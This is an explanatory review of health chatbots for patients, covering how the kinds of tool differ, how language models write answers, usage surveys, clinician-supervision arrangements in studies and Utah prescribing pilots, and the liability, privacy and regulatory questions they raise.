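# Educating patients about the limits of health chatbots and the differences between them

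## The kinds of conversational AI a patient may meet

Conversational AI is software that takes questions and replies in ordinary language. Patients ask it about symptoms, test results, medicines and whether to see a doctor. They may use it in a chat app, on a hospital's website or in their clinic's portal. The screens look much alike, but there are four kinds of tool. A scripted agent follows fixed rules and replies only with prepared text. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a public service for questions on any subject. It runs on a large language model, a program that learned to write from very large amounts of text. A consumer health chatbot is a chatbot, or a section of one, that a company offers to the public for health questions, with no clinician following the conversation. A clinician-supervised agent works within a care service, where a named or on-call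 clinician checks some or all of what it does.

Suppose a 55-year-old man wakes at two in the morning with new chest pain and asks a chatbot whether it is serious. New chest pain can mean a heart attack, and he would do better to call the emergency number. But people do ask chatbots, and the response they get depends on which one they use.

A scripted agent on a hospital's website compares a patient's words with a list written by its developers. If "chest pain" is on the list, everyone who types those words gets the same message telling them to call an ambulance. If the developers planned only for questions about parking and appointments, the patient gets the main menu again, or the number of a cardiology clinic that opens at nine.

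A general-purpose chatbot composes its reply on the spot. It will very likely list possible causes, name warning signs such as sweating or pain that spreads to the arm, and urge the patient to get emergency help. But it has only what he has typed to go on, so if he writes instead that he must have pulled a muscle and asks for a stretch, it may suggest one.

A consumer health chatbot does much the same, but with more information about the patient. If he has connected his medical records and his watch, the reply may take into account his blood pressure tablets and resting heart rate. No clinician sees the exchange. A clinician-supervised agent may ask him similar questions, but a nurse or doctor can read his answers, correct the reply or phone him. Whether anyone does so overnight depends on how the service has arranged its checks.

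*Applications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Breast Cancer Care Delivery and Education* (Seripenah, Ikechukwu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 54 studies of AI in the care of people already diagnosed with breast cancer. Only nine studies concerned tools for patients. Three of those used scripted chatbots, four used ChatGPT, and two used statistical predictions from patients' own reports. The reviewers want policymakers to treat conversational agents that are part of a clinical service separately from generative AI that patients use unsupervised.

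Commercial products make it harder to sort chatbots into kinds. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described the health section as a separate space within ChatGPT that was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the release to US users on 23 July, with the option to connect Apple Health and medical records. The same app now contains both a general-purpose chatbot and a consumer health chatbot. Apple followed in November with a study app that, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026), answers health questions from medical research and links to the peer-reviewed papers. Apple built it with OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, and uses its own technology to put the research into plain language. Readers who can understand a clinical paper can check a claim by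 opening the links.

### How a large language model writes an answer

Developers first train the model on books, websites, scientific papers and much else. The model predicts the next piece of text in each passage, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the piece that actually follows slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can reproduce grammar, the tone of a doctor's letter and many medical facts, because all of these help it predict text. Later, people and sometimes other models grade sample answers, and developers adjust the numbers again to favour the kinds of answers that score well. Much of a chatbot's courteous, orderly manner comes from this stage, along with its habit of recommending a doctor.

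When the man asks about his chest, the software combines his message with the company's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, and any records or search results the product supplies. It splits all this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. This randomness is one reason the same question can get different answers.

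If q stands for everything the model received beforehand, the probability of an answer that consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ is

P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

Each factor measures how well a piece of text fits the text before it, not whether the statement is true of this man's heart. The models are still right very often because accurate statements are common in good medical writing and graders prefer them. Suppose the reply so far runs "Pain that gets worse when you press on the chest usually comes from the". The model might give "muscles" a probability of 60% and "heart" 1% (the figures are invented). "Muscles" is a sensible continuation and is true for most people with such pain, but it may be wrong for him, and the sentence would read the same either way.

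A chatbot's wrong answers read as well as its right ones because the same procedure writes both. Correct grammar and a reassuring tone appear in nearly all the training text, so the model almost never gets them wrong. A particular dose or a rare drug interaction may appear in only a few places, and the model still has to produce a next token when it has little to go on. People tend to slow down or trail off when they guess, but a model writes its guesses in full sentences at its usual speed. Models do write hedges, but they generate them the same way as any other text, so a patient cannot count on finding one where it belongs. Many newer products write out intermediate steps or search the web before they answer. This removes some errors, but the remaining ones read just as smoothly.

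Developers can set a chatbot's style separately from its content. Casino, Martínez-Ballesté and Batista (2026), in *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance*, gave four models the same patient profile and question, and asked for replies in five emotional tones and at three reading levels. The models matched the reading level with almost no error, but matched the tone less consistently. The study deliberately did not test clinical correctness. Patients can't judge whether advice is sound by how warm or simple it is, because those qualities reflect how the software was told to write.

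The patient's wording also affects the answer. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) gives an example from Naheed Ali, a physician in Miami. Someone who says they are always tired and asks which supplements help will probably get a list of iron, B12 and vitamin D, but may not be prompted to consider thyroid problems, anaemia, sleep apnoea or depression. Every item on the list could be accurate and the answer could still mislead, because the person asking had assumed that the remedy was a supplement.

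A scripted agent gives replies that its authors wrote in advance, using rules that link a button or phrase to a reply, and does not predict text. Clinicians at the hospital can therefore read every sentence before any patient does, which is impossible with a model that writes a new text each time. However, the agent cannot answer questions its authors did not foresee, and its texts stay the same until someone revises them. Its failures are often easy to spot because the menu appears again. But a rule can also pick the wrong text, and a misplaced paragraph from a hospital looks as official as the right one. Some scripted agents accept typed questions and match them to prepared replies, so patients cannot tell which kind of tool they are using from a free-text box alone.

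### How many people use these tools, and what they accept

About a third of American adults ask AI about their health. In a representative poll of 1,343 adults by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, 32% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their physical or mental health. That was level with social media and far behind health professionals (80%) and search engines (68%). The poll ran from 24 February to 2 March 2026. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. Gallup's figure, from more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, was 25%, but its question covered only the previous 30 days (PBS, 2026). Given the different questions, the three figures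 agree fairly well and do not show a trend.

The real audience is probably larger. KFF points out that many search engines now show AI-written summaries, so people who never open a chatbot may still read similar text. OpenAI says more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health questions each week, up from 230 million in January (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*).

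King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) drew on a March 2026 survey of 2,093 adults in Britain. Fifteen per cent had asked a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a general practitioner (GP) or another part of the National Health Service (NHS), and 25% had asked one in addition to contacting these services. These shares could be somewhat high because the sample came from an online panel, whose members may well use chatbots more than other adults do.

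*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), published in October, reports what the June sample would accept from AI in health care. Acceptance fell as the stakes rose. For translation, 78% were open to AI, most of them only if a human does a final review. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% wanted no AI at all and 5% would let it decide alone. In their own care, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Asked how such use would affect patients' health, 37% expected better outcomes and 36% expected worse.

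Attitudes of this kind are a poor guide to what people do with their own phones. A quarter of adults in the same survey use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, which is close to the purpose that OpenAI disclaims. Adults under 30 are among the most pessimistic about AI in medicine, with 45% expecting worse outcomes, yet 44% of them ask chatbots about health. Among people aged 65 and over, 42% expect better outcomes but only 17% ask. Among all adults, enthusiasm does go with use, as 60% of those who feel mainly excited about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who feel mainly concerned. Trust also differs with experience. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount for health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. A poll cannot show whether using AI made people trust it or whether they used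 it because they already did.

Many patients also do not know whether a provider has used AI in their care. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 16% said a provider had, 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. Of the 16%, fewer than a quarter understood very well how the provider had used it. Kikuchi's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that 72% think it is extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when it uses AI.

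### Why people ask a chatbot

Speed is the main reason people use AI for health. In KFF's poll, 65% of those who had done so called quick or immediate information a major reason. Someone with chest pain at two in the morning can call an emergency service, but someone with a rash or a puzzling lab result has few other places to turn at that hour. Lab results often arrive before any explanation does, and 28% of KFF's users gave that as a major reason for using AI. In Pew's survey, a fifth of all adults used chatbots to understand lab results, and slightly more used them to learn about a diagnosis a doctor had already made. These people are trying to understand their medical care, and a rule against chatbots would leave them without an explanation until their next appointment.

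Fewer users cite cost or access to care, but these reasons matter more to those who do. In KFF's survey, 19% of users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% cited the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment. Cost was cited by 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000, and 38% of those under 30 had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Better-off Americans are still more likely to be users (48% of upper-income adults in Pew's survey, against 28% of lower-income adults), so the typical user is not someone shut out of care. In Britain, where GP visits are free, the obstacle is more often time. In a King's College London survey, a quarter of people who had used AI for health put long waits for NHS services among their top three reasons, and 39% had been unsure whether their problem was serious enough to bother a GP.

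Some people use chatbots to keep their questions private from other people. In KFF's survey, 36% of users said that feeling more comfortable looking things up privately was a major reason for using AI, and 18% of all adults in Pew's survey ask chatbots about matters they are uncomfortable talking about. Privacy from companies is a separate concern. Although 77% of the public worry about what happens to medical information in AI tools, 41% of AI health users have uploaded some. Embarrassment may also matter less than these surveys suggest. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) presented imagined situations to a representative Dutch sample of 1,388 people, who were less willing to consult a chatbot about sensitive conditions than about less sensitive ones. However, the study measured stated intentions, and an average can hide a minority who would consider discussing such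 conditions only with a chatbot.

Most people use the tools alongside professional care. After asking AI about a physical problem, 58% of the users KFF surveyed went on to see a doctor or other provider; after asking about mental health, 42% saw a professional. Some of the rest did not need a doctor, and others should have seen one. King's College London found that 21% of people who had used AI for health had at some point decided against seeking professional care because of a chatbot's response, but it could not separate the harmless cases from the dangerous ones. Tanatarova describes a lawsuit by a Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. He alleges that he delayed treatment because of ChatGPT's responses and almost died as a result.

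Advising patients to avoid chatbots would therefore deprive many people of something useful, especially those with no doctor to ask instead. If patients are going to use these tools anyway, three questions follow. What does a patient need to understand about each kind of tool to use it sensibly? How can this be taught, and does teaching it change what patients do or only how they answer a questionnaire? Does disclosure, which means telling patients that AI is involved, who checks it or how it can fail, make them less likely to follow wrong advice without making them reject correct advice?

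## What clinician supervision means

Clinician supervision here means that a clinician sees what the chatbot has told a particular patient and can change it or contact the patient. In some services a doctor reads each answer before the patient sees it. In others a doctor reads the conversation up to a week later, or reads one case in ten. Patients who hear that a chatbot is supervised may assume that a doctor checks every answer first. How much protection supervision gives depends largely on when the clinician looks.

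Clinicians commonly supervise health chatbots in five ways. A clinician can approve each message before the software sends it, or watch the conversation live and interrupt. The software can bring in a clinician when a case is outside its limits, but then nobody reviews the cases it fails to flag. A clinician can also read every conversation afterwards, or only a sample. The wording that patients see rarely distinguishes between these arrangements. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes software that renews prescriptions as working "with physician oversight", which could mean that a physician approves every renewal or checks one in ten.

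"Designed by doctors" describes none of the five, because doctors can write a chatbot's rules and test it before launch without ever seeing a conversation. PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff* reports that the same Utah software, made by Doctronic, works from rules that clinicians defined and regulators approved, and can authorise a refill that meets those rules without a physician looking at the request at the time. Even if the rules are excellent, the clinicians who wrote them are not there to notice that a patient has misunderstood a question. The same is true of a hospital's scripted agent if nobody reads what patients type into it.

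### Approval before the patient reads the answer

In *Conversational AI in health*, Li, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment they ran at Google with 18 people who had real skin complaints and believed they were chatting with an autonomous AI. Ten were writing to a dermatologist playing the chatbot. The other eight received replies from Med-PaLM 2, a language model Google had tuned for medical questions, after a dermatologist had read each reply and edited it where necessary.

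The dermatologists stepped in most often when the model offered a diagnosis before it had asked enough questions. Afterwards they rated its diagnostic assessment as consistent with their own in four of the eight cases, and its suggested next steps as appropriate in all eight. Participants in both groups were less worried after the chat. One person in the supervised group called the information "very helpful and trustworthy" and credited the chatbot, though a dermatologist may have rewritten part of it. The experiment is far too small to show how safe such a service would be, and it was not designed to compare the two groups' outcomes. But it illustrates that patients cannot tell from a chat window whether a clinician is editing the replies.

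Editing line by line also ties up a specialist for the whole chat, which lasted half an hour on average. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that moves the approval to the end of the chat. It adapts AMIE, Google's research system for diagnostic conversations, to interview the patient without giving any individual diagnosis or advice. A second program screens each reply and rewrites any that contains advice. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

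The researchers tested this with actors in 60 invented cases. Early-career physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews and were also barred from giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing whether AMIE or a clinician had done the interview. According to automated scoring, AMIE listed the correct diagnosis first in 82% of its cases, compared with 53% for the physicians and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The human groups were at some disadvantage, since few doctors are used to taking a history by text and withholding their opinion. The reviewing physicians sent AMIE's message, with or without changes, in 56 of the 60 cases.

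### A physician watching live

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tested AMIE with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. They recruited 100 adults who had urgent-care appointments at a large primary care practice in Boston, and each chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, as points to discuss with their doctor, so the researchers had a physician watch every chat over a shared screen, with the camera off. The physician was to stop the chat if the patient asked or became very distressed, if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, or if the conversation could lead to clinical harm.

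The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats. They addressed patients in three: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. Eight weeks later the researchers compared AMIE's suggested diagnoses with the patients' records. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments, and put it first for 55.

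These results come from a group with few dangerous cases. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. None of the patients needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed. When nothing goes wrong in n cases, the true rate of problems can still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which for these 100 chats is 3 in 100.

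The clinic's own doctors were meant to provide a second check, and they received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. Although the study was well staffed, in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, about a quarter, the doctors said they had not had a chance to read them. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and send it by email, which took time. Closer integration with the clinic's records could fix this particular problem.

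### Review within minutes at Alan

Alan, a French health insurer, has let its members chat with physicians since 2020. In 2024 it added Mo, an assistant that combines several large language models. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté et al., 2024), whose authors were mostly Alan employees, reports a three-week evaluation of Mo. Mo first restates the patient's concern and asks whether the patient wants to begin with the AI or wait for a physician. Its messages appear in a different colour from the doctors'. They go to the patient at once, and a GP must rate each one within 15 minutes. The GP can stop Mo at any point, phone the patient in an emergency, or hide a message, in which case the GP must take over. Afterwards, the GP reads the whole exchange and writes to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

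Patients started 1,566 conversations during Mo's operating hours. The software excluded 640 because they concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress. The researchers offered Mo in 474 of the remaining 926, chosen at random, and left the other 452 to physicians alone. Mo began 340 conversations and completed 298.

| | Offered Mo, with a GP supervising | Physicians alone |
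|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.42 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 3.73 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the information (out of 4) | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Feeling heard and understood (out of 4) | 3.72 | 3.70 |

The differences in satisfaction and clarity were statistically significant but small. Patients rated only about a fifth of the conversations, and their average age was 32, so we can learn little from the scores about older people with several illnesses. The scores also reflect Mo and a doctor together, because everyone who finished a conversation with Mo then heard from a doctor. This may be why trust held up.

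The supervising GPs rated 95% of the 298 completed conversations good or excellent. Of Mo's 1,265 messages, they rated 45 as poor and hid three. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation, but judged no conversation dangerous overall. By the same 3/n rule, zero in 298 is compatible with a true rate of dangerous conversations of up to about 1 in 100.

At Alan, GPs review Mo's messages very soon after they are sent. In the group that was offered Mo, patients typically replied within about a minute, while the GP had 15 minutes to review. A patient could therefore read a wrong message, and answer several more, before anyone hid it. This hardly matters for a question about a rash, but it could matter for someone who is about to take a second dose of a medicine.

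### From approval to samples in Utah

In October 2026 KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported that Nolla Health's app was prescribing for some patients in Utah. The app drafts an acne treatment plan from a questionnaire and a face scan. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the company's three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

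Patients of the same app get different supervision depending on when they sign up. Two doctors approve the prescription for patient 50, while patient 300 gets a review that may come a week after the prescription. Patient 900 has a one in ten chance of routine review. All patients can message a physician through the app at any time.

Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to move to the next stage. These are substantial requirements, but they cannot rule out rare harms. If none of 100 patients has a serious event, the true rate could still be 3%. With 500 patients, it could still be 0.6%. This evidence may be enough for acne, which the company chose because the risks are low, but it would be a weak basis for letting software adjust heart medicines.

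Doctronic's renewal pilot, which began in January 2026, follows a similar path for 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, gives the first threshold as 250 renewals in each drug class, with a random sample of about 10% reviewed later.

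In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately and objected that nobody had consulted it beforehand. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objected to the staging itself because it was concerned that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" as a pilot proceeds.

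Vedadi and colleagues note that some physicians who supervise nurse practitioners review charts or prescriptions without sitting in on consultations. Defenders of staged pilots can cite this as a precedent, but the comparison holds only in part, because a nurse practitioner can lose their licence and can notice problems in a patient that no written rule covers.

### How many errors each arrangement lets through

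An invented example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose an agent gives 10,000 answers, of which 300 contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors he or she sees. Let E be the number of errors, s the share of them that the reviewer sees before the patient does, and c the share of those that the reviewer catches. The number that reach patients is

E × (1 − s × c).

If a reviewer must approve every answer before it is sent, s is 1 and 300 × (1 − 0.7) = 90 errors reach patients. If the reviewer sees only flagged answers, and the software flags 40% of the bad ones, s is 0.4 and 300 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) = 216 errors reach patients. If review happens only after answers are sent, s is 0 and all 300 reach patients.

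| Arrangement (invented figures) | Answers the reviewer reads | Errors that reach patients | Errors found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every answer | 10,000 | 90 | 0 |
| Review of flagged answers only | those flagged | 216 | 0 |
| Review of every answer afterwards | 10,000 | 300 | 210 |
| 5% check afterwards | 500 | 300 | about 10 |

Live monitoring falls between the first and third rows, because the patient may read an error but can hear the correction within minutes. Finding an error later can still help. If a reviewer finds a wrong dose after two days, the clinic can phone the patient, provided it has their number and someone to make the call.

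The 5% check does poorly here because its purpose is to find recurring mistakes. Each wrong answer has a 3.5% chance (0.05 × 0.7) of being sampled and recognised. But if the agent makes the same mistake with 50 patients, the reviewer has about an 83% chance of catching it at least once, and the developers can then correct it for later patients. Sampling can therefore improve a service over time, but it does almost nothing for the patient using it today.

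### Whether the reviewer catches the errors

The 70% catch rate in this example is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If a reviewer who must approve all 10,000 answers grows careless and catches only 28% of the errors, 216 get through, the same number as when an attentive reviewer reads only the flagged answers. If two independent reviewers, as in Nolla's first stage, each miss 30% of the errors, both should in theory miss the same error only 9% of the time, letting 27 through. But two people who start from the same persuasive draft may well overlook the same errors.

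A review queue encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion with too little checking. In the invented example, 97% of the drafts contain no serious error, so a reviewer who approved everything unread would be wrong about only three drafts in 100 and might not hear about those for weeks, if ever. Drafts with serious errors also read as smoothly as the rest.

There is little direct evidence on how well clinicians catch health chatbots' errors. Neither Alan's researchers nor Google's planted known errors to see how many a reviewer would miss. Alan's GPs gave Mo high marks, but GPs who approved too readily would have done the same. The physicians who supervised AMIE in Boston warned that patients and clinicians could rely on it too much, and that its suggestions could lead doctors to settle on a conclusion too early. In 25 of the 44 surveys from doctors who had seen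 AMIE's output, the doctor thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in the visit, possibly for the better.

Vedadi and colleagues came closest to measuring what a review adds. Independent physicians rated the diagnoses before and after the reviewers' edits. The edits did not improve the diagnosis in 56 of AMIE's 60 cases, and made it worse in 13 of those. The raters also thought the reviewers had edited the notes inappropriately in most cases. The reviewers did more than rubber-stamp the notes. They saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they read, and they consistently corrected details that the software had made up. Many of their edits simply shortened AMIE's long notes, which raters who prefer full notes might mark down. The cases were simulated, and the reviewers were new to the task. Still, the human check improved few diagnoses in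 this experiment, which is a reason to measure a reviewer's contribution before relying on it.

Workload makes careful checking harder. In the same study, reviewing an AMIE case took about 60% of the time that physicians had needed for a complete text consultation in an earlier experiment, and reviewers said in interviews that it was hard work. Some of the Boston doctors complained that transcripts arrived outside their usual preparation time, so they had to review the same patient twice. In the invented example, at two minutes an answer, approving all 10,000 would take 333 hours and checking 5% of them about 17. A clinic that adopted the agent to save time will be tempted to check only the 5%.

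Requiring clinicians to approve each message also delays replies. In the Alan trial, the typical wait for a reply was 12 seconds in the group that was offered Mo and nearly five minutes with physicians alone. Approving each message would have eliminated most of that gain. Supervision is also limited to clinicians' working hours. At the time of the trial, Mo ran from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m. and Alan's physicians were available until midnight, so a man with chest pain at 2 a.m. would have reached neither. Even a short wait for approval would be dangerous for him. Clinicians can pre-approve an instruction to call an ambulance so that the software can send it immediately.

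Even a reviewer who misses errors gives the patient three things that an unsupervised chatbot does not: a record that someone else can read, follow-up, and a person who has to answer for the advice. Doctronic's software logs every decision, so health systems and regulators can later work out what happened. Two of the Boston patients never had their appointments, but the researchers could see from the charts that both later saw their own doctors and came to no harm. Nobody checks on a person who closes a public chatbot and decides to wait. A count of errors does not measure these benefits, and for a patient with a continuing illness they may matter more than the difference between 90 and 216.

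### Who is responsible when a clinic's agent errs

When a clinic's own agent gives wrong advice, the mistake happens within a professional relationship. Clinicians work under a licence, which an authority can restrict or withdraw. They and the clinic owe the patient a duty of care, a legal obligation to provide treatment with reasonable skill, and a patient harmed by a breach of that duty can seek compensation. The details vary by country.

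Suppose a clinic's agent tells a woman on blood thinners that she can take ibuprofen for her back, and she has a serious bleed. If a physician approved the message, the advice is the physician's, much as if he had typed it. Alan and Google's researchers both take this view. Alan's physicians are responsible for Mo, and the physician who reviews an AMIE case remains accountable for the decision. If the clinic checks only a sample of messages, no clinician made the decision, and the issue is whether it was reasonable to let the agent answer such questions with so little checking. The developer may share the blame.

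In the Stanford Law School interview *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the law professor Michelle Mello says that courts have hardly begun to apply these principles to AI, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic says it has taken out a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind. Mello also warns of scope creep, in which approval of one modest use soon leads to many more. By the time of the interview, Utah had already cleared another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medications.

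Licensing is just as difficult, because software has no licence. Dinsmore's lawyers list unlicensed practice of medicine among the main legal concerns about the Doctronic pilot. Utah has responded with a temporary agreement that relaxes particular rules for one company. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls this a significant departure from the way states usually regulate medical practice. Slides by the Utah official Zach Boyd list liability and unlicensed practice among the topics stakeholders want the state to examine.

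Utah's agreement with Nolla (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) settles some of this for the acne pilot. Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring and running the service. Its terms of use may not exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's output, and the state reviews those terms before the service opens. Patients who suffer physical harm keep their legal remedies, except where the agreement itself relaxes the law. The state also says it does not endorse the product, so its authorisation is not a mark of quality.

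It is fair to hold clinicians responsible only if they can act on what they see. Alan's GPs can stop the agent, take over or phone the patient. The physicians who reviewed AMIE's notes could send the message or request a follow-up, but told the researchers they wanted more ways to escalate a case and to contact the patient themselves. If a clinic gives its reviewers only an approve button and a long queue, their supervision mostly determines who gets blamed for mistakes.

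Medical confidentiality also applies to a clinic's agent. Patients can expect the clinic to treat the transcript like any other part of their record, even when an outside company runs the software. Alan asks for separate consent before language models process a member's health data. Nolla may not sell its users' data and may share it only in listed circumstances, such as with a pharmacy that fills the prescription. But in the Boston study, fewer than half of patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, although their own clinic had invited them to use it. This professional duty does not cover public chatbots, so what happens to a health question there depends on the company's terms and general privacy law.

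## What public chatbots can and cannot do for a patient

Health in ChatGPT is the main example of a consumer health chatbot here because OpenAI describes how it works in some detail and outside researchers tested it within weeks of its first release in January 2026.

### What Health in ChatGPT adds

The main addition is the user's own data. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, a user can connect records from supported US hospitals and clinics, from One Medical (a chain of primary care clinics) and from Function Health (which sells laboratory tests). Apple Health, which stores health readings on the iPhone, passes on data from watches and fitness apps. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* that OpenAI extended the service in November to Android phones, its desktop app and Dots, an assistant that can send reminders unprompted.

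ChatGPT can use this data to compare a new cholesterol result with the last three, or to summarise what has changed since an appointment. Its answers depend on the record being accurate, and OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay listed after a patient has stopped taking it. A patient can correct this, but the correction changes only the profile in ChatGPT, not the hospital's record.

ChatGPT no longer keeps health conversations separate, though many people may still believe it does because OpenAI launched its health product that way in January. OpenAI dropped the separate space in July, after finding that more than 70% of early testers' health conversations took place outside it. ChatGPT can now use connected health data in any conversation, for example to find a restaurant that suits someone with an allergy. Chats from the old version remain in a project of their own, and users who want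 a similar separation have to set up their own project.

In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected data. Since September, new connections follow the user's general setting for plugins, which is "Allow low-risk actions" by default. This option is one step above "Allow read actions" on the menu, so ChatGPT can probably read a new user's records without asking each time.

OpenAI promises not to use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its models or target advertising. Health questions that use no connected data follow the user's ordinary ChatGPT settings, which may allow training. If a user disconnects a hospital, OpenAI deletes the synced copy within 30 days, but any result that has appeared in a chat stays there until the user deletes the chat. Health conversations can also create memories that affect later answers, although the synced records do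 not create memories directly.

### What it leaves out

ChatGPT cannot examine the man with chest pain, even if he has connected his watch and his records. An emergency doctor would want an electrocardiogram from leads on his chest and a blood test for damaged heart muscle, and would look at his colour and breathing. His records, however complete, describe his condition at earlier visits.

OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that it works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Their work may well make the answers better, but none of them follows a patient's conversation. ChatGPT can send an automatic update when a new record arrives or a trend in the data changes, but no one has to check whether the patient acted on it.

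### Privacy law and device law

The main US law on medical privacy, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health care providers, insurers and the firms that handle data on their behalf. Those firms must sign a contract called a business associate agreement. HIPAA does not cover a company merely because people have given it health information. OpenAI does not offer a business associate agreement for Health in ChatGPT, and directs hospitals and doctors to separate products that support HIPAA compliance.

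A hospital's copy of a blood test keeps its HIPAA protection, but the copy a patient shares with ChatGPT falls under OpenAI's privacy notice and general consumer law. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen warns in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026) that sharing medical records with AI can expose people to new risks.

Consumer law still gives some protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and a federal rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about a data breach. Some states go further. Washington, for instance, requires companies to get consent before collecting health data for most purposes beyond providing the service a person asked for. In the European Union and the UK, data protection law treats health information as especially sensitive, whoever holds it.

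Whether US law treats software as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. The law covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a maker's claims when judging intent. Congress has exempted some software, including general wellness apps and certain tools that support clinicians' decisions, but the exemption for decision-support tools does not cover those meant for patients. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" advises users and also helps keep the product outside device regulation.

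Marty Makary, speaking as FDA commissioner early in 2026, said that some software can provide health information without FDA regulation, according to Gizmodo. In practice, a company can offer a consumer health chatbot to millions of people without first showing a regulator how often it recognises an emergency. Information and diagnosis are hard to separate in a conversation, because someone who wants to know what a raised white cell count means may type almost the same words as someone who wants something close to a diagnosis, such as whether their own count means leukaemia.

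### What happened when people asked about symptoms

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford that tested whether chatbots help the public decide what to do about symptoms. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK scenarios from a set of ten that doctors wrote, each describing a person's symptoms and ordinary details of their life. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Clinicians call this second decision triage, which means judging how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it.

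The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different large language model: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta or Command R+ from Cohere. The fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Separately, the researchers gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
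|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | about 47% | about the same as people using the models |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming a condition than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. The first result is more surprising, because the models almost always named the condition correctly when given the full scenario.

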